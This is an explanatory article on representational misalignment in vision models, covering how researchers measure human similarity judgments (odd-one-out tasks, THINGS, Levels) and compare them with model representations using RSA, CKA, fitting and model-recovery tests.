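# Representational misalignment: how vision models organise what they see differently from people

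## What representational misalignment means

A computer-vision model is a program that takes an image and produces an output, such as the name of an object or a set of similar photographs. Most such models today are neural networks, which turn each image into a list of numbers before producing an answer. The model treats two images as similar if their lists are similar. Representational misalignment is a difference between how a model organises images by similarity and how people organise the same images. It can exist even in a model that names objects as accurately as a person does.

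*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) illustrates the difference with photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. When asked which image fits least well with the other two, most people pick the starfish, while most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff, who work at Google DeepMind, attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture. Their article presents the results of a longer study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025).

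Psychologists call this test the odd-one-out task. People and models often give the same answer. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both pick the cake. With lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree among themselves, so there is no settled human answer to compare with a model's. With the fox, starfish and cat, people largely agree, but the models give another answer. Lampinen and Greff report many such triplets, across models with quite different training.

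### How a network represents an image

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. These numbers are a poor guide to content, since a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them even when the image still shows the same object. A neural network processes the numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights.

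The list that comes out near the end is the image's representation, or embedding. For ViT-B, a common mid-sized Vision Transformer, it contains 768 numbers, according to Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) in the preprint of the same study. These numbers are coordinates that place each image at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where lengths and angles work as they do in a plane.

Researchers read similarity off these points with one of two formulas. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

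x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both lists, so it depends only on the angle between them. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The choice of formula can change which of two points counts as more similar to a third. For example, the point (3, 4) has a larger dot product with (12, 9) than with (6, 8), 72 versus 50, but a smaller cosine, 0.96 versus 1.

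To find a model's odd one out, researchers compute the similarity of each pair of images in a triplet and count the image left out of the most similar pair as the model's choice. A vision model therefore "picks" the cat only in the sense that its representations of the fox and the starfish are the most similar pair. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) measured similarity with the cosine, because it nearly always matched people's choices at least as well as the dot product did. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the dot product. Both groups took the representations from a layer close to the output, where they found the best match with people.

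A network turns a representation into a label with a readout, which is usually a single linear step. The readout has one list of weights per category. It scores each category by taking the dot product of that category's weights with the representation and adding a constant, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. Researchers can also fit a readout to a model that has already been trained. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for models that had never been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They wanted to measure how accurately a readout could predict ImageNet labels from those models' representations.

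### Kinds of vision model

Models with the same architecture can differ in what their training rewards, and three kinds come up repeatedly in this field.

A supervised classifier learns from images that people have labelled. Training raises the correct category's score and lowers the others. The ViT-B classifier in the Google DeepMind study learned this way from ImageNet.

A self-supervised model learns from images without labels. In a common version, the training program makes two altered copies of one photograph, for example by cropping it two ways, and adjusts the model's weights until both copies have similar representations. The DINO models are an example.

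A vision-language model learns from images together with text. CLIP and SigLIP each have one network for images and another for text, and training pulls each image's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CapPa instead learns to write the caption. Multimodal language models such as Google's Gemini, which accept images and text and reply in text, also count as vision-language models. It was still unclear in October 2026 how human-like their internal organisation is, according to *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026).

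### Levels of abstraction

People can put the same object into several categories at once. A poodle is also a dog and an animal. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defined a category's level of abstraction by how inclusive it is, with more inclusive categories at higher levels. The paper distinguished three levels, which psychologists still use.

| Level | Household example | Road example | Animal example |
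|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | furniture | vehicle | animal |
| Basic | chair | car | dog |
| Subordinate | kitchen chair | sports car | poodle |

In a series of experiments, Rosch and colleagues found that the basic level is the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. One experiment had 200 students list the attributes of 90 everyday objects and categories. Chairs, which form a basic-level category, have similar shapes, and people make similar movements when they use them. Members of a superordinate category, such as furniture, share much less. A chair and a lamp hardly look alike, and people use them differently.

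This matters for vision models because an image shows only how things look. Two poodles look alike, and a poodle looks roughly like a golden retriever. A poodle and an owl don't look much alike, but people still group them together as animals and keep both well apart from a truck. A model that arranged images purely by appearance could reproduce much of the human arrangement at the lower levels, such as dogs, but fail to reproduce it at the top level, such as animals.

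### The definition

Representational misalignment is a difference between a model's similarity structure and people's for the same set of images. A similarity structure is the full table of how similar each image is to every other. The model's table comes from its representations, while the human table comes from people's judgments because nobody can read a person's concepts directly.

The comparison must use tables because the coordinates are not comparable. One model may use 768 numbers per image and another 1,152, and a person supplies none. Misalignment comes in degrees and can vary with the level of abstraction. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe models that capture the relations among dog breeds quite well but those between dogs and fish much less systematically. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines the opposite property, representational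 alignment, as the degree to which a model's representations match those of humans for the same stimuli. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a 2023 survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, proposed common terms for the field.

Although this definition uses people as the reference, a model can differ from them without being at fault. A program that sorts photographs by colour, for example, would be correct to put a green lizard beside a fern. According to the 2024 preprint, human judgment contains flaws and contradictions, and a perfect match with it may not always be desirable in a technical system.

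"Alignment" is also used in two other senses. It can refer to the match between the image and text representations of a single vision-language model. Sharma and Saxena (2026) study the gap between these in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, without using human judgments. It can also refer to whether a system has the aims people want it to have, whereas representational misalignment concerns how the system organises what it sees.

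### Why correct labels do not settle the matter

A model can label every image correctly without organising the images even roughly as people do. To illustrate this, suppose there are six images, two of dogs, two of lizards and two of ferns. Two models each represent an image with two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and all the points lie on a circle around the origin. The angle of each point then determines its position, and the cosine similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their points.

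| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0° and 10° | 0° and 10° |
| Lizards | 40° and 50° | 120° and 130° |
| Ferns | 120° and 130° | 80° and 90° |
| Similarity of first dog and first lizard | 0.77 | −0.50 |
| Similarity of first dog and first fern | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of first lizard and first fern | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Odd one out | fern | dog |

Each model has a readout whose weights for a category point midway between that category's two images. Every image lies 5° from its own category's direction and at least 35° from any other, so both models label all six images correctly. Their similarity structures still differ. Model A places the lizards near the dogs, as people would if they were thinking of animals, while Model B places them near the ferns.

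Real models can organise images much as Model B does. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a ViT-B classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. This arrangement does no harm when the task is to tell lizards from ferns, but it matters when someone asks for a category that the readout was not built for. Suppose a user shows each model the first dog as its only example of "animal" and the first fern as its only example of "plant", and the program gives each new image the label of the nearer example. Model A then labels the lizards as animals, while Model B labels them as plants.

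If someone swaps the dog and lizard readout weights in Model A, the model mislabels four of the six images, but the points in the sketch don't move, so their similarity structure stays the same. A model can therefore have either low accuracy or representational misalignment without the other.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version of this for simple networks with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into a representation h = W₁x, and the readout turns that into an output W₂h. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same for every input. But the representation becomes Qh, and the dot product between two items changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. Unless Q only rotates or reflects the space, the similarities generally change. To show how much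 freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues took a network that placed items correctly in a hierarchy of categories and chose its weights so that the items' representations traced the outline of an elephant.

Real vision models are not linear. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to networks with one non-linear hidden layer. Its simplest case adds a unit to the hidden layer and gives it a readout weight of zero. This changes the similarity between images but not the output. Changes of this kind produced networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables.

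These proofs concern small networks, and they show what is possible rather than what training tends to produce. Braun and colleagues also found conditions that remove the freedom. If a network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the training data determine its similarity table. Networks that have to withstand random disturbances to their weights are also pushed towards representations that reflect the task. Good performance on new inputs imposes no such limit. There is therefore some reason to expect order in a trained network's representations, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether they are organised the way people's are.

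Full-sized models show a similar pattern. In their 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation across models between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.099). The 2025 study measured agreement at different levels of abstraction. Supervised classifiers and SigLIP-type models agreed with people on 82 to 94 percent of triplets when two images came from one class and the third from another. When all three came from broadly different categories, the ViT-B classifier agreed with people on 36 percent, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing.

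## Measuring how people organise what they see

How well a model agrees with people depends on what researchers count as the human answer. They infer how people organise concepts from behaviour, usually by asking them which things are alike. They could instead ask people to rate each object's properties, such as its size, and calculate similarities from those ratings, but they would then have to decide in advance which properties count and how much. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that a similarity judgment leaves this choice to the participant. But the researcher then has to work out which properties the participant used.

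The question of how similar two objects are is also vague. People may compare everyday objects by appearance, by use or by where they are usually found. O'Toole and Keane (2013), in *Cognitive residues of similarity*, note that most experimenters just ask for "similarity" and leave participants to interpret the word.

### Ratings, arrangements and choices

The most direct task is to rate pairs. In one dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, people rated pairs of pictures from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Because people judge each pair separately, their ratings can reveal judgments that don't fit any simple spatial arrangement. However, n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 items, 4,950 for 100 and about 1.7 million for 1,854. People may also use the scale differently over time, since they can't see their earlier ratings.

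Participants can judge similarity faster by arranging images on a screen, dragging similar ones close together and dissimilar ones apart, because placing one image sets its distance from all the others. But a screen has only two dimensions, so participants can place at most three images equally far from one another, even if they find four equally different.

Kriegeskorte and Mur solved this by having each person make several arrangements. The participant first arranges the whole set, and an algorithm then picks smaller groups to arrange, favouring pairs it has little evidence about. If all the faces were crowded into one corner, a later screen might show only faces, which the participant can spread out. The algorithm combines the arrangements using the ratios between distances, because a centimetre represents a different degree of dissimilarity on each screen.

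The odd-one-out task doesn't require people to rate similarity on a scale, and the third image gives them a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. However, each choice shows only which of the three pairs is most similar, not by how much, and 1,854 objects make 1.06 billion possible triplets.

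These tasks can measure different aspects of perceived similarity. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them, with 100 online participants for each. With photographs of natural objects, sorting tasks mainly captured semantic features, meaning what the objects are. Tasks based on response speed, such as finding an image quickly among others, mainly captured visual features, and choice tasks captured both. The differences were smaller for abstract stimuli. The same model could therefore match the same people well on one task and less well on another.

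### The THINGS data

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report the largest collection of judgments in this field, gathered with the odd-one-out task. The THINGS database has 26,107 photographs of 1,854 nameable objects, but the similarity experiment used only one photograph per object. Through online crowdsourcing, 12,340 people made 4.70 million choices.

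That is less than half a percent of the possible triplets. It can be enough if people rely on a limited number of properties, because each choice then also provides information about triplets that nobody has judged. For example, if people often group a tomato with other foods, a researcher can predict how they will judge it alongside a food it has never been shown with.

### From choices to dimensions with names

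Researchers turn the choices into an embedding with a method called SPoSE, short for sparse positive similarity embedding. Each object gets a list of numbers, none of them negative, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives the formula for the probability that people choose objects i and j as the most similar pair in a triplet that also contains k:

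P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the three probabilities add up to one.

For a small example, suppose there are only three dimensions. The values below are invented.

| | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
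| Table | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Wine | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the triplet of tomato, milk and table, the similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, since tomato has zeros on the other two dimensions. Tomato and table get 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and milk and table get 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2. The exponentials of these three numbers are about 4.48, 1.35 and 1.22, which add up to 7.05. The model therefore predicts that people will pair tomato with milk, leaving table as the odd one out, 64 percent of the time (4.48 / 7.05). It predicts that they will pair tomato with table 19 percent of the time and milk with table 17 percent.

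If wine replaces the table, tomato and wine have a similarity of 1.2, and milk and wine have a similarity of 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. The probability of pairing tomato with milk falls to 21 percent, while the probability of pairing milk with wine is 63 percent. The similarity of tomato and milk is still 1.5, so they are a less likely choice only because milk and wine are more similar.

Fitting works in the other direction. A program starts from random values and adjusts them to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. It minimises

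−Σ log P(pair chosen on trial t) + λ Σ (all values in the embedding)

The first sum runs over the trials. The second penalises large values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes a value to zero unless that value helps enough to predict people's choices. This makes the embedding sparse, meaning that each object has clearly positive values on only a few dimensions. Dimensions that end up near zero for every object can be dropped.

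Sparsity and the ban on negative values also make it possible to name the dimensions. Rotating all the points together would not change any predicted choice, since dot products stay the same. But the new axes would be mixtures with no obvious name, such as some food minus some furniture. Most rotations create negative values or turn zeros into nonzero values, so the two constraints rule them out or penalise them. As Mahner and colleagues explain, the dimensions also cannot cancel each other out, so two objects become similar only by sharing properties. People name a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

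An earlier set of 1.46 million choices produced 49 dimensions, with names such as "colourful" and "animal-related". With the full data, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66, partly because some old dimensions split. For example, "plant-related" and "green" became separate dimensions. The names are interpretations, and in Mahner and colleagues' study, two raters judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic but found about 7 percent unclear.

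*VICE*, a successor to SPoSE, also estimates how certain each value is. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) found that it predicted choices as well as SPoSE or better, and that its dimensions were more consistent across random starting points.

### Noise ceilings

The 66-dimension embedding predicted 64.13 percent of the choices that Hebart and colleagues had not used to fit it. People often disagree about the same triplet, which limits how many choices any model can predict. If 60 out of 100 people pick the starfish, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 60 of them.

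Researchers can estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by showing the same triplets to many people, finding the share who gave the most common answer to each, and averaging those shares. For THINGS, Muttenthaler and colleagues use a ceiling of 66.67 percent. Hebart and colleagues' estimates, from three sets of repeated triplets, range from 67.67 to 68.91 percent. The embedding is therefore within about five points of the best score expected from any fixed set of answers. Since guessing scores a third, the useful range on THINGS is only about 33 points.

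### The Levels dataset

THINGS triplets are random draws from 1,854 objects, so most compare quite different kinds of thing rather than, say, three dogs. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a second dataset, Levels, to test several levels of abstraction separately.

The researchers recruited 508 people online and kept 473, after removing those who missed too many easy check questions, were often too slow or did not finish. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet. ImageNet has many dog and bird categories, so the researchers grouped its categories into 717 broader classes and sampled evenly from these. The instructions explained that people could go by appearance or by meaning.

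| Triplet type | Images shown | Agreement among people | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Three different categories | 61.92% | 3.25 s |
| Fine | Three from the same category | 65.92% | 3.07 s |
| Class-boundary | Two from one category, one from another | 89.21% | 2.04 s |

The agreement figures come from a leave-one-out method. The researchers set aside one person's answer to a triplet and check whether it matches the majority of the other four. They repeat this for each person and average the results over all triplets. If four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat, each of the four matches the majority of the rest and the fifth does not, so agreement on that triplet is 80 percent.

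A model can score above this kind of ceiling because Muttenthaler and colleagues compare its choice with the majority answer. In this example, a model that picks the starfish scores 100 percent, although people reached only 80 percent. A score above the ceiling on Levels means that the model predicts the typical answer better than one person does, not that it is more humanlike than people.

Response times are a second measure of uncertainty, since people tend to take longer over harder choices. Within each type of triplet, people were slower where they disagreed more, with correlations of 0.325 for coarse triplets, 0.364 for fine ones and 0.443 for class-boundary ones. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in response times, so a slow answer is only a rough sign of an ambiguous triplet.

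People agreed least on coarse triplets, where the ViT-B classifier also did worst. The human reference is therefore least consistent at the level where the models differ from it most. Human disagreement cannot fully explain the classifier's result, though, because people still matched one another far more often than the classifier matched them. Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) suggested in an early report on the data, *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, that people may use individual strategies when a triplet has no obvious answer.

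### Context

SPoSE gives each pair of objects one fixed similarity. In the tomato example, the third object changed the choice only by offering a better or worse alternative. Context may also change how similar two things seem. Kriegeskorte and Mur mention that a cat and a dog might appear more alike when the set also includes a bird. A spatial model can account for this by letting context change the weight of each dimension.

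Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model that takes context into account when choosing the odd one out of three images. In one example, the images showed a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The cart could go with the dog, because both pictures contain an animal, or with the canoe, because both show a vehicle. When a picture of a deer served as context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out. The context-sensitive model also chose the canoe, while a model without context chose the dog.

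The context-sensitive model takes representations from an existing vision model and computes the similarity of images i and j, given context image c, as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of the two images after an adjustment that is the same in every context. A small network calculates the matrix A_c from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary dot product. Other matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, so a context image of a deer can make "contains an animal" count for more and "is a vehicle" count for less.

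Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million triplets and tested it on another 125,710. They compared it with a version that had the fixed adjustment but no context. Across six vision models, adding context raised odd-one-out accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. For example, accuracy rose from 59.8 to 68.7 percent for a version of DINOv2 already retrained on human judgments.

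The way they made the triplets complicates this result. In the original experiment, participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues used the central image as the context, combined the two chosen images with one of the six rejected ones, and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. But someone shown a horse-drawn cart might pick a horse and a wagon, which both resemble the cart without much resembling each other. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the original task didn't require the two chosen images to be alike. A model given the central image could also score well by finding the image least like it, even if context never changed how similar the other images seemed to people. Each trial also came from a single participant. The experiment shows that the context image helps predict people's choices, but it is weaker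 evidence about how their sense of similarity shifts.

### Whose structure it is

Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, with 16 to 20 other triplets in between. People repeated their own answer 86.34 percent of the time, well above the ceiling of about 68 percent set by agreement between people. Some may have remembered their first answer, so the 86.34 percent figure is probably too high. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the variation counted as noise in the ceiling comes from stable differences between individuals.

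In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn how individuals differ in judging similarity. Eight people each spent 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers started from DreamSim, a model that represents each image with 1,792 numbers and was trained to match the judgments of people in general. For each participant, they used 80 of the photographs to learn a weight for each number, then predicted the similarities among the other 20. They repeated this with different splits of the photographs.

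On average, the correlation with a person's own judgments rose from 0.245 for the general model to 0.314 for the personalised one, and it rose for all eight people. Some of the gain could come from adapting DreamSim to the arrangement task rather than to the person. But the personalised models also reproduced much of the pattern of similarity between participants' judgments (a correlation of 0.766), which a correction shared by everyone would not explain. The improvement is modest, and eight people are too few to show how much individuals vary in general.

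In a much larger study, *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analysed ten datasets with about 20,000 participants to find out what form the differences take. One possibility is that people share the same dimensions and differ only in how much weight they give each one. The average would then be a reasonable but imprecise guide to everyone. This account was enough for faces. Given 20 odd-one-out choices from a person, a model that adjusted the weights predicted 65.0 percent of that person's other choices about faces, compared with 58.8 percent for a model of the average person.

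With ratings of artworks, by contrast, most people tended to rate the same kind of art higher, abstract or figurative, but 28 percent favoured the other kind. For them, the average was wrong even about which kind they preferred. That share was much smaller when a different group judged the same artworks. An average can therefore depend heavily on who took part, but these ratings measure liking rather than similarity, so they don't show that people organise images in opposite ways.

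There is less evidence about culture, and it is indirect. The THINGS objects represent the vocabulary of American English, which Hebart and colleagues list as a possible source of bias. The Levels participants had to be fluent in English and aged 18 to 50. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) reviews experiments that found cultural differences in related abilities. In one, Masuda and Nisbett compared how Japanese and American viewers described animated underwater scenes. Other researchers suggested that the differences came from the surroundings people were used to. But people who describe a scene differently may still group its objects in the same way.

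Averaging can also make different groups look the same. Suppose 100 people are asked to pick the odd one out from a red apple, a red ball and a banana. If 50 always go by colour and pick the banana, while 50 always go by kind and pick the ball, the choices split evenly. They would also split evenly if all 100 people wavered between the two answers. An embedding fitted to the pooled choices would give colour and kind similar weight in both cases, although nobody in the first group weighs them that way.

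Fitting a separate embedding for each person would avoid this but would take far more data. The THINGS participants averaged about 380 choices each, while the embedding contains 1,854 × 66 = 122,364 values. Higashi's approach needs fewer choices because everyone shares the same description of the images, and the model estimates only four numbers for each person.

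## Comparing a model's similarity structure with people's

Once researchers have one similarity table for people and another for a model, they have to choose a measure for comparing them. The choice matters because the same two tables can match well by one measure and badly by another.

### Correlating the two tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the tables directly. The procedure has four steps:

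1. Choose a set of images and use the same ones for people and the model.
2. Fill in the human table from ratings, arrangements or odd-one-out choices.
3. Fill in the model's table by computing the cosine or dot product for every pair of representations.
4. List each pair once, leaving out the similarity of an image to itself, and correlate the two lists.

Researchers often use the Spearman correlation for the last step. It replaces the values in each list with ranks, so only the order of the pairs matters. If there are no ties, the formula is

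ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other.

Here is an invented example with four images: a lizard, a dog, a leaf and a lime.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard–dog | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 | 9 |
| Leaf–lime | 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
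| Lizard–leaf | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 4 |
| Lizard–lime | 0.20 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog–lime | 0.15 | 5 | 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog–leaf | 0.10 | 6 | 0.20 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 0.6. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is only 0.27.

The model and people choose the same odd one out in only one of the four triplets, which is slightly worse than guessing, even though a Spearman correlation of 0.6 looks like fair agreement. Given the lizard, the dog and the leaf, people choose the leaf because lizard and dog are their most similar pair, while the model chooses the dog because its most similar pair is lizard and leaf. They agree only on the dog, the leaf and the lime.

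The opposite can happen too. Suppose a second model gives leaf–lime a similarity of 0.9, lizard–dog 0.8, dog–leaf 0.4, dog–lime 0.3, lizard–lime 0.2 and lizard–leaf 0.1. Its Spearman correlation with people is only 0.37, because it reverses the order of the four pairs that combine an animal with a plant. Yet it agrees with people on all four triplets, because none of those pairs is the most similar in any triplet.

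RSA gives every pair of images the same weight, including pairs that people consider more or less unrelated, while the odd-one-out task depends only on which pair in each triplet is closest. In the first model, one misplaced image, the lizard, makes three of the four choices wrong, but the correlation still benefits from the pairs that the model ranks correctly. Four images make an extreme case, but the two measures differ for the same reason on larger sets.

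### Giving a model the odd-one-out task

In each triplet of images, the model's odd one out is the image that remains after pairing the two it represents most similarly. The model's accuracy is the share of triplets on which its odd one out matches the human choice.

This procedure gives one answer per triplet but doesn't show how close the decision was. To get probabilities, researchers divide the model's similarities by a number T, called the temperature, and put the results into the softmax, the exponential formula that SPoSE uses. A lower T concentrates the probability on the most likely answer. With T = 1, the first model above rejects the dog 47.5 percent of the time, the leaf 28.8 percent and the lizard 23.6 percent. With T = 0.1, it rejects the dog 99.2 percent of the time.

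Changing T doesn't affect accuracy, because the most likely answer stays the same. T matters when researchers want a model to imitate the variability of human answers. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) adjusted T separately for each model until the average probability of its most likely answer was 67.8 percent, their leave-one-out estimate of the noise ceiling for THINGS.

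### What the measures ignore

Each of these measures is unaffected by some changes to a model's representations. Suppose a model represents each image with two numbers, how animal-like it is and how green it is. The dog is at (1, 0), the lizard at (1, 2) and the leaf at (0, 2). The dot product is 4 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and leaf, so the dog is the odd one out.

Rotating all three points together leaves the dot products unchanged, as with SPoSE. Doubling every number makes all the dot products four times as large but keeps their order the same. Neither change therefore affects RSA or odd-one-out accuracy. This is usually what researchers want, because neither the direction of the axes nor the overall size of the numbers affects which images the model treats as alike.

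Reweighting, by contrast, can reverse the model's answer. If we triple only the first number, the dot product of lizard and dog rises to 9 while that of lizard and leaf stays at 4, so the model now rejects the leaf, as people do. The representation contains the same information as before, but the relative weight of "animal-like" and "green" has changed.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is another common measure, mostly for comparing one network with another. It first subtracts the average representation from every image's representation, so moving all the points by the same amount makes no difference. It then builds a table of dot products for each system. If K and L are the two tables, the simplest version is

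CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all entries. This amounts to treating each table as one long list and taking the cosine of the two lists. Like RSA, CKA ignores rotation and overall scale but is sensitive to reweighting. Avitan and Golan describe a 2019 experiment by Kornblith and colleagues on networks that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA could tell which layers corresponded, while more flexible measures could not, though those measures may have failed because the researchers didn't test them on new data.

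None of these scores shows where two systems agree. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) describe CKA and related measures as a coarse geometric view that doesn't identify which features the systems share. In the lizard example, a reader who saw only the score of 0.6 would not know that the disagreement was about the lizard.

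### Comparing a representation as it stands or after fitting

Because reweighting can change the result so much, researchers have to decide whether to allow it. In zero-shot evaluation, they compare a model's unmodified representations with human judgments. In linear probing, they first fit the weights to some of the human judgments, then test the reweighted representations on the rest. Researchers can also use such a fit to change a model permanently, but here they use it only for measurement.

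The fit multiplies each representation x by a matrix W and computes similarities from the result, xW. If W is diagonal, it has one weight per dimension, as in the example where we tripled the first number. A full matrix can also mix dimensions. For a representation of 1,024 numbers, a diagonal matrix has 1,024 adjustable values and a full one has 1,048,576.

A program fits W to people's choices much as it fits a SPoSE embedding, with a penalty that keeps W from fitting chance patterns in the data. Avitan and Golan penalised W for departing from a matrix that multiplies every dimension by the same number. A strong penalty therefore preserves the original similarity structure, apart from its overall scale.

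A model that does well without fitting has distances that resemble people's. Doing well after fitting shows that a linear step can recover much of the human structure from information in the model's representations, even if the model's own distances emphasise something else. In the earlier example of the dog, lizard and leaf, the model does poorly without fitting but well with it.

Some fitting seems reasonable. Individuals differ from one another, and Avitan and Golan argue that a complete match is unlikely to emerge on its own, even in a model that processes images much as people do. But fitting changes the results a lot. The table shows six of the 20 models they tested on the THINGS choices, always with images left out of the fit. Guessing would score 33.3 percent.

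| Model | Training | Unfitted | Diagonal W | Full W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Image labels | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Images with text | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Image labels | 44.9% | 47.5% | 53.5% |
| DINOv2-L | Images only | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| SimCLR-L | Images only | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Image labels | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

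After fitting, the gap between the best and worst of the 20 models shrinks from about 17 points to 9, and their order changes. SimCLR-L rises from 17th place to 5th, and ConvNeXt-L falls from 6th to 16th. Which model is most like people therefore depends on whether fitting is allowed.

### Can the best-fitting model be the wrong one?

Several models can predict people's choices almost equally well after fitting. Avitan and Golan tested whether it is safe to infer that the best predictor is the closest to human vision. Nobody knows the right answer for real people, so they ran a model-recovery study, in which they replaced the people with a known model and checked whether the usual analysis could identify it.

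The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers fitted each of the 20 models to 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS and set its temperature so that its answers varied about as much as people's.
2. They picked one fitted model as the source and drew random answers from its probabilities for a new set of triplets. These synthetic answers took the place of human data.
3. They fitted all 20 models to the synthetic answers from scratch. The source model also started again from its original representations.
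4. They scored every model on triplets made only of images that the fit had not used. Recovery succeeded if the source model came first.

Each of the 20 models was the source for 30 random samples of triplets at each dataset size, which makes 600 runs per size. The 18 sizes ranged from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets. Picking a model at random would be right 5 percent of the time.

| Candidates | Training triplets | Source model came first |
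|---|---|---|
| 20 models | Thousands | Less than 20% of runs |
| 20 models | 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 20 models | 4.2 million | Less than 80% |
| 30 models | 4.2 million | About 70% |

More data helped, but accuracy levelled off below 80 percent. Even with about as many judgments as THINGS contains, the analysis picked the wrong model in more than one run in five. The test was also easier than a real experiment, because the true source of the judgments was always among the candidate models. In a real experiment, the source is the human visual system, which is never one of the candidates.

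The researchers also ran an easier test, checking whether the winning model had the same kind of training as the source (image labels, images only, or images with text). With 30 candidates and 4.2 million triplets, it did in 73.7 percent of runs, and it had the same main kind of architecture (convolutional network or vision transformer) in 70.3 percent. A good fitted score is therefore uncertain evidence even about what kind of model resembles people.

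Avitan and Golan tested whether larger representations win because they give the fit more numbers to adjust. They reduced every model to 500 dimensions and repeated the simulations, but recovery did not improve. The CLIP model in the table above often won when another model had produced the data, and four of the 20 models ranked on average below second place on data they had produced themselves.

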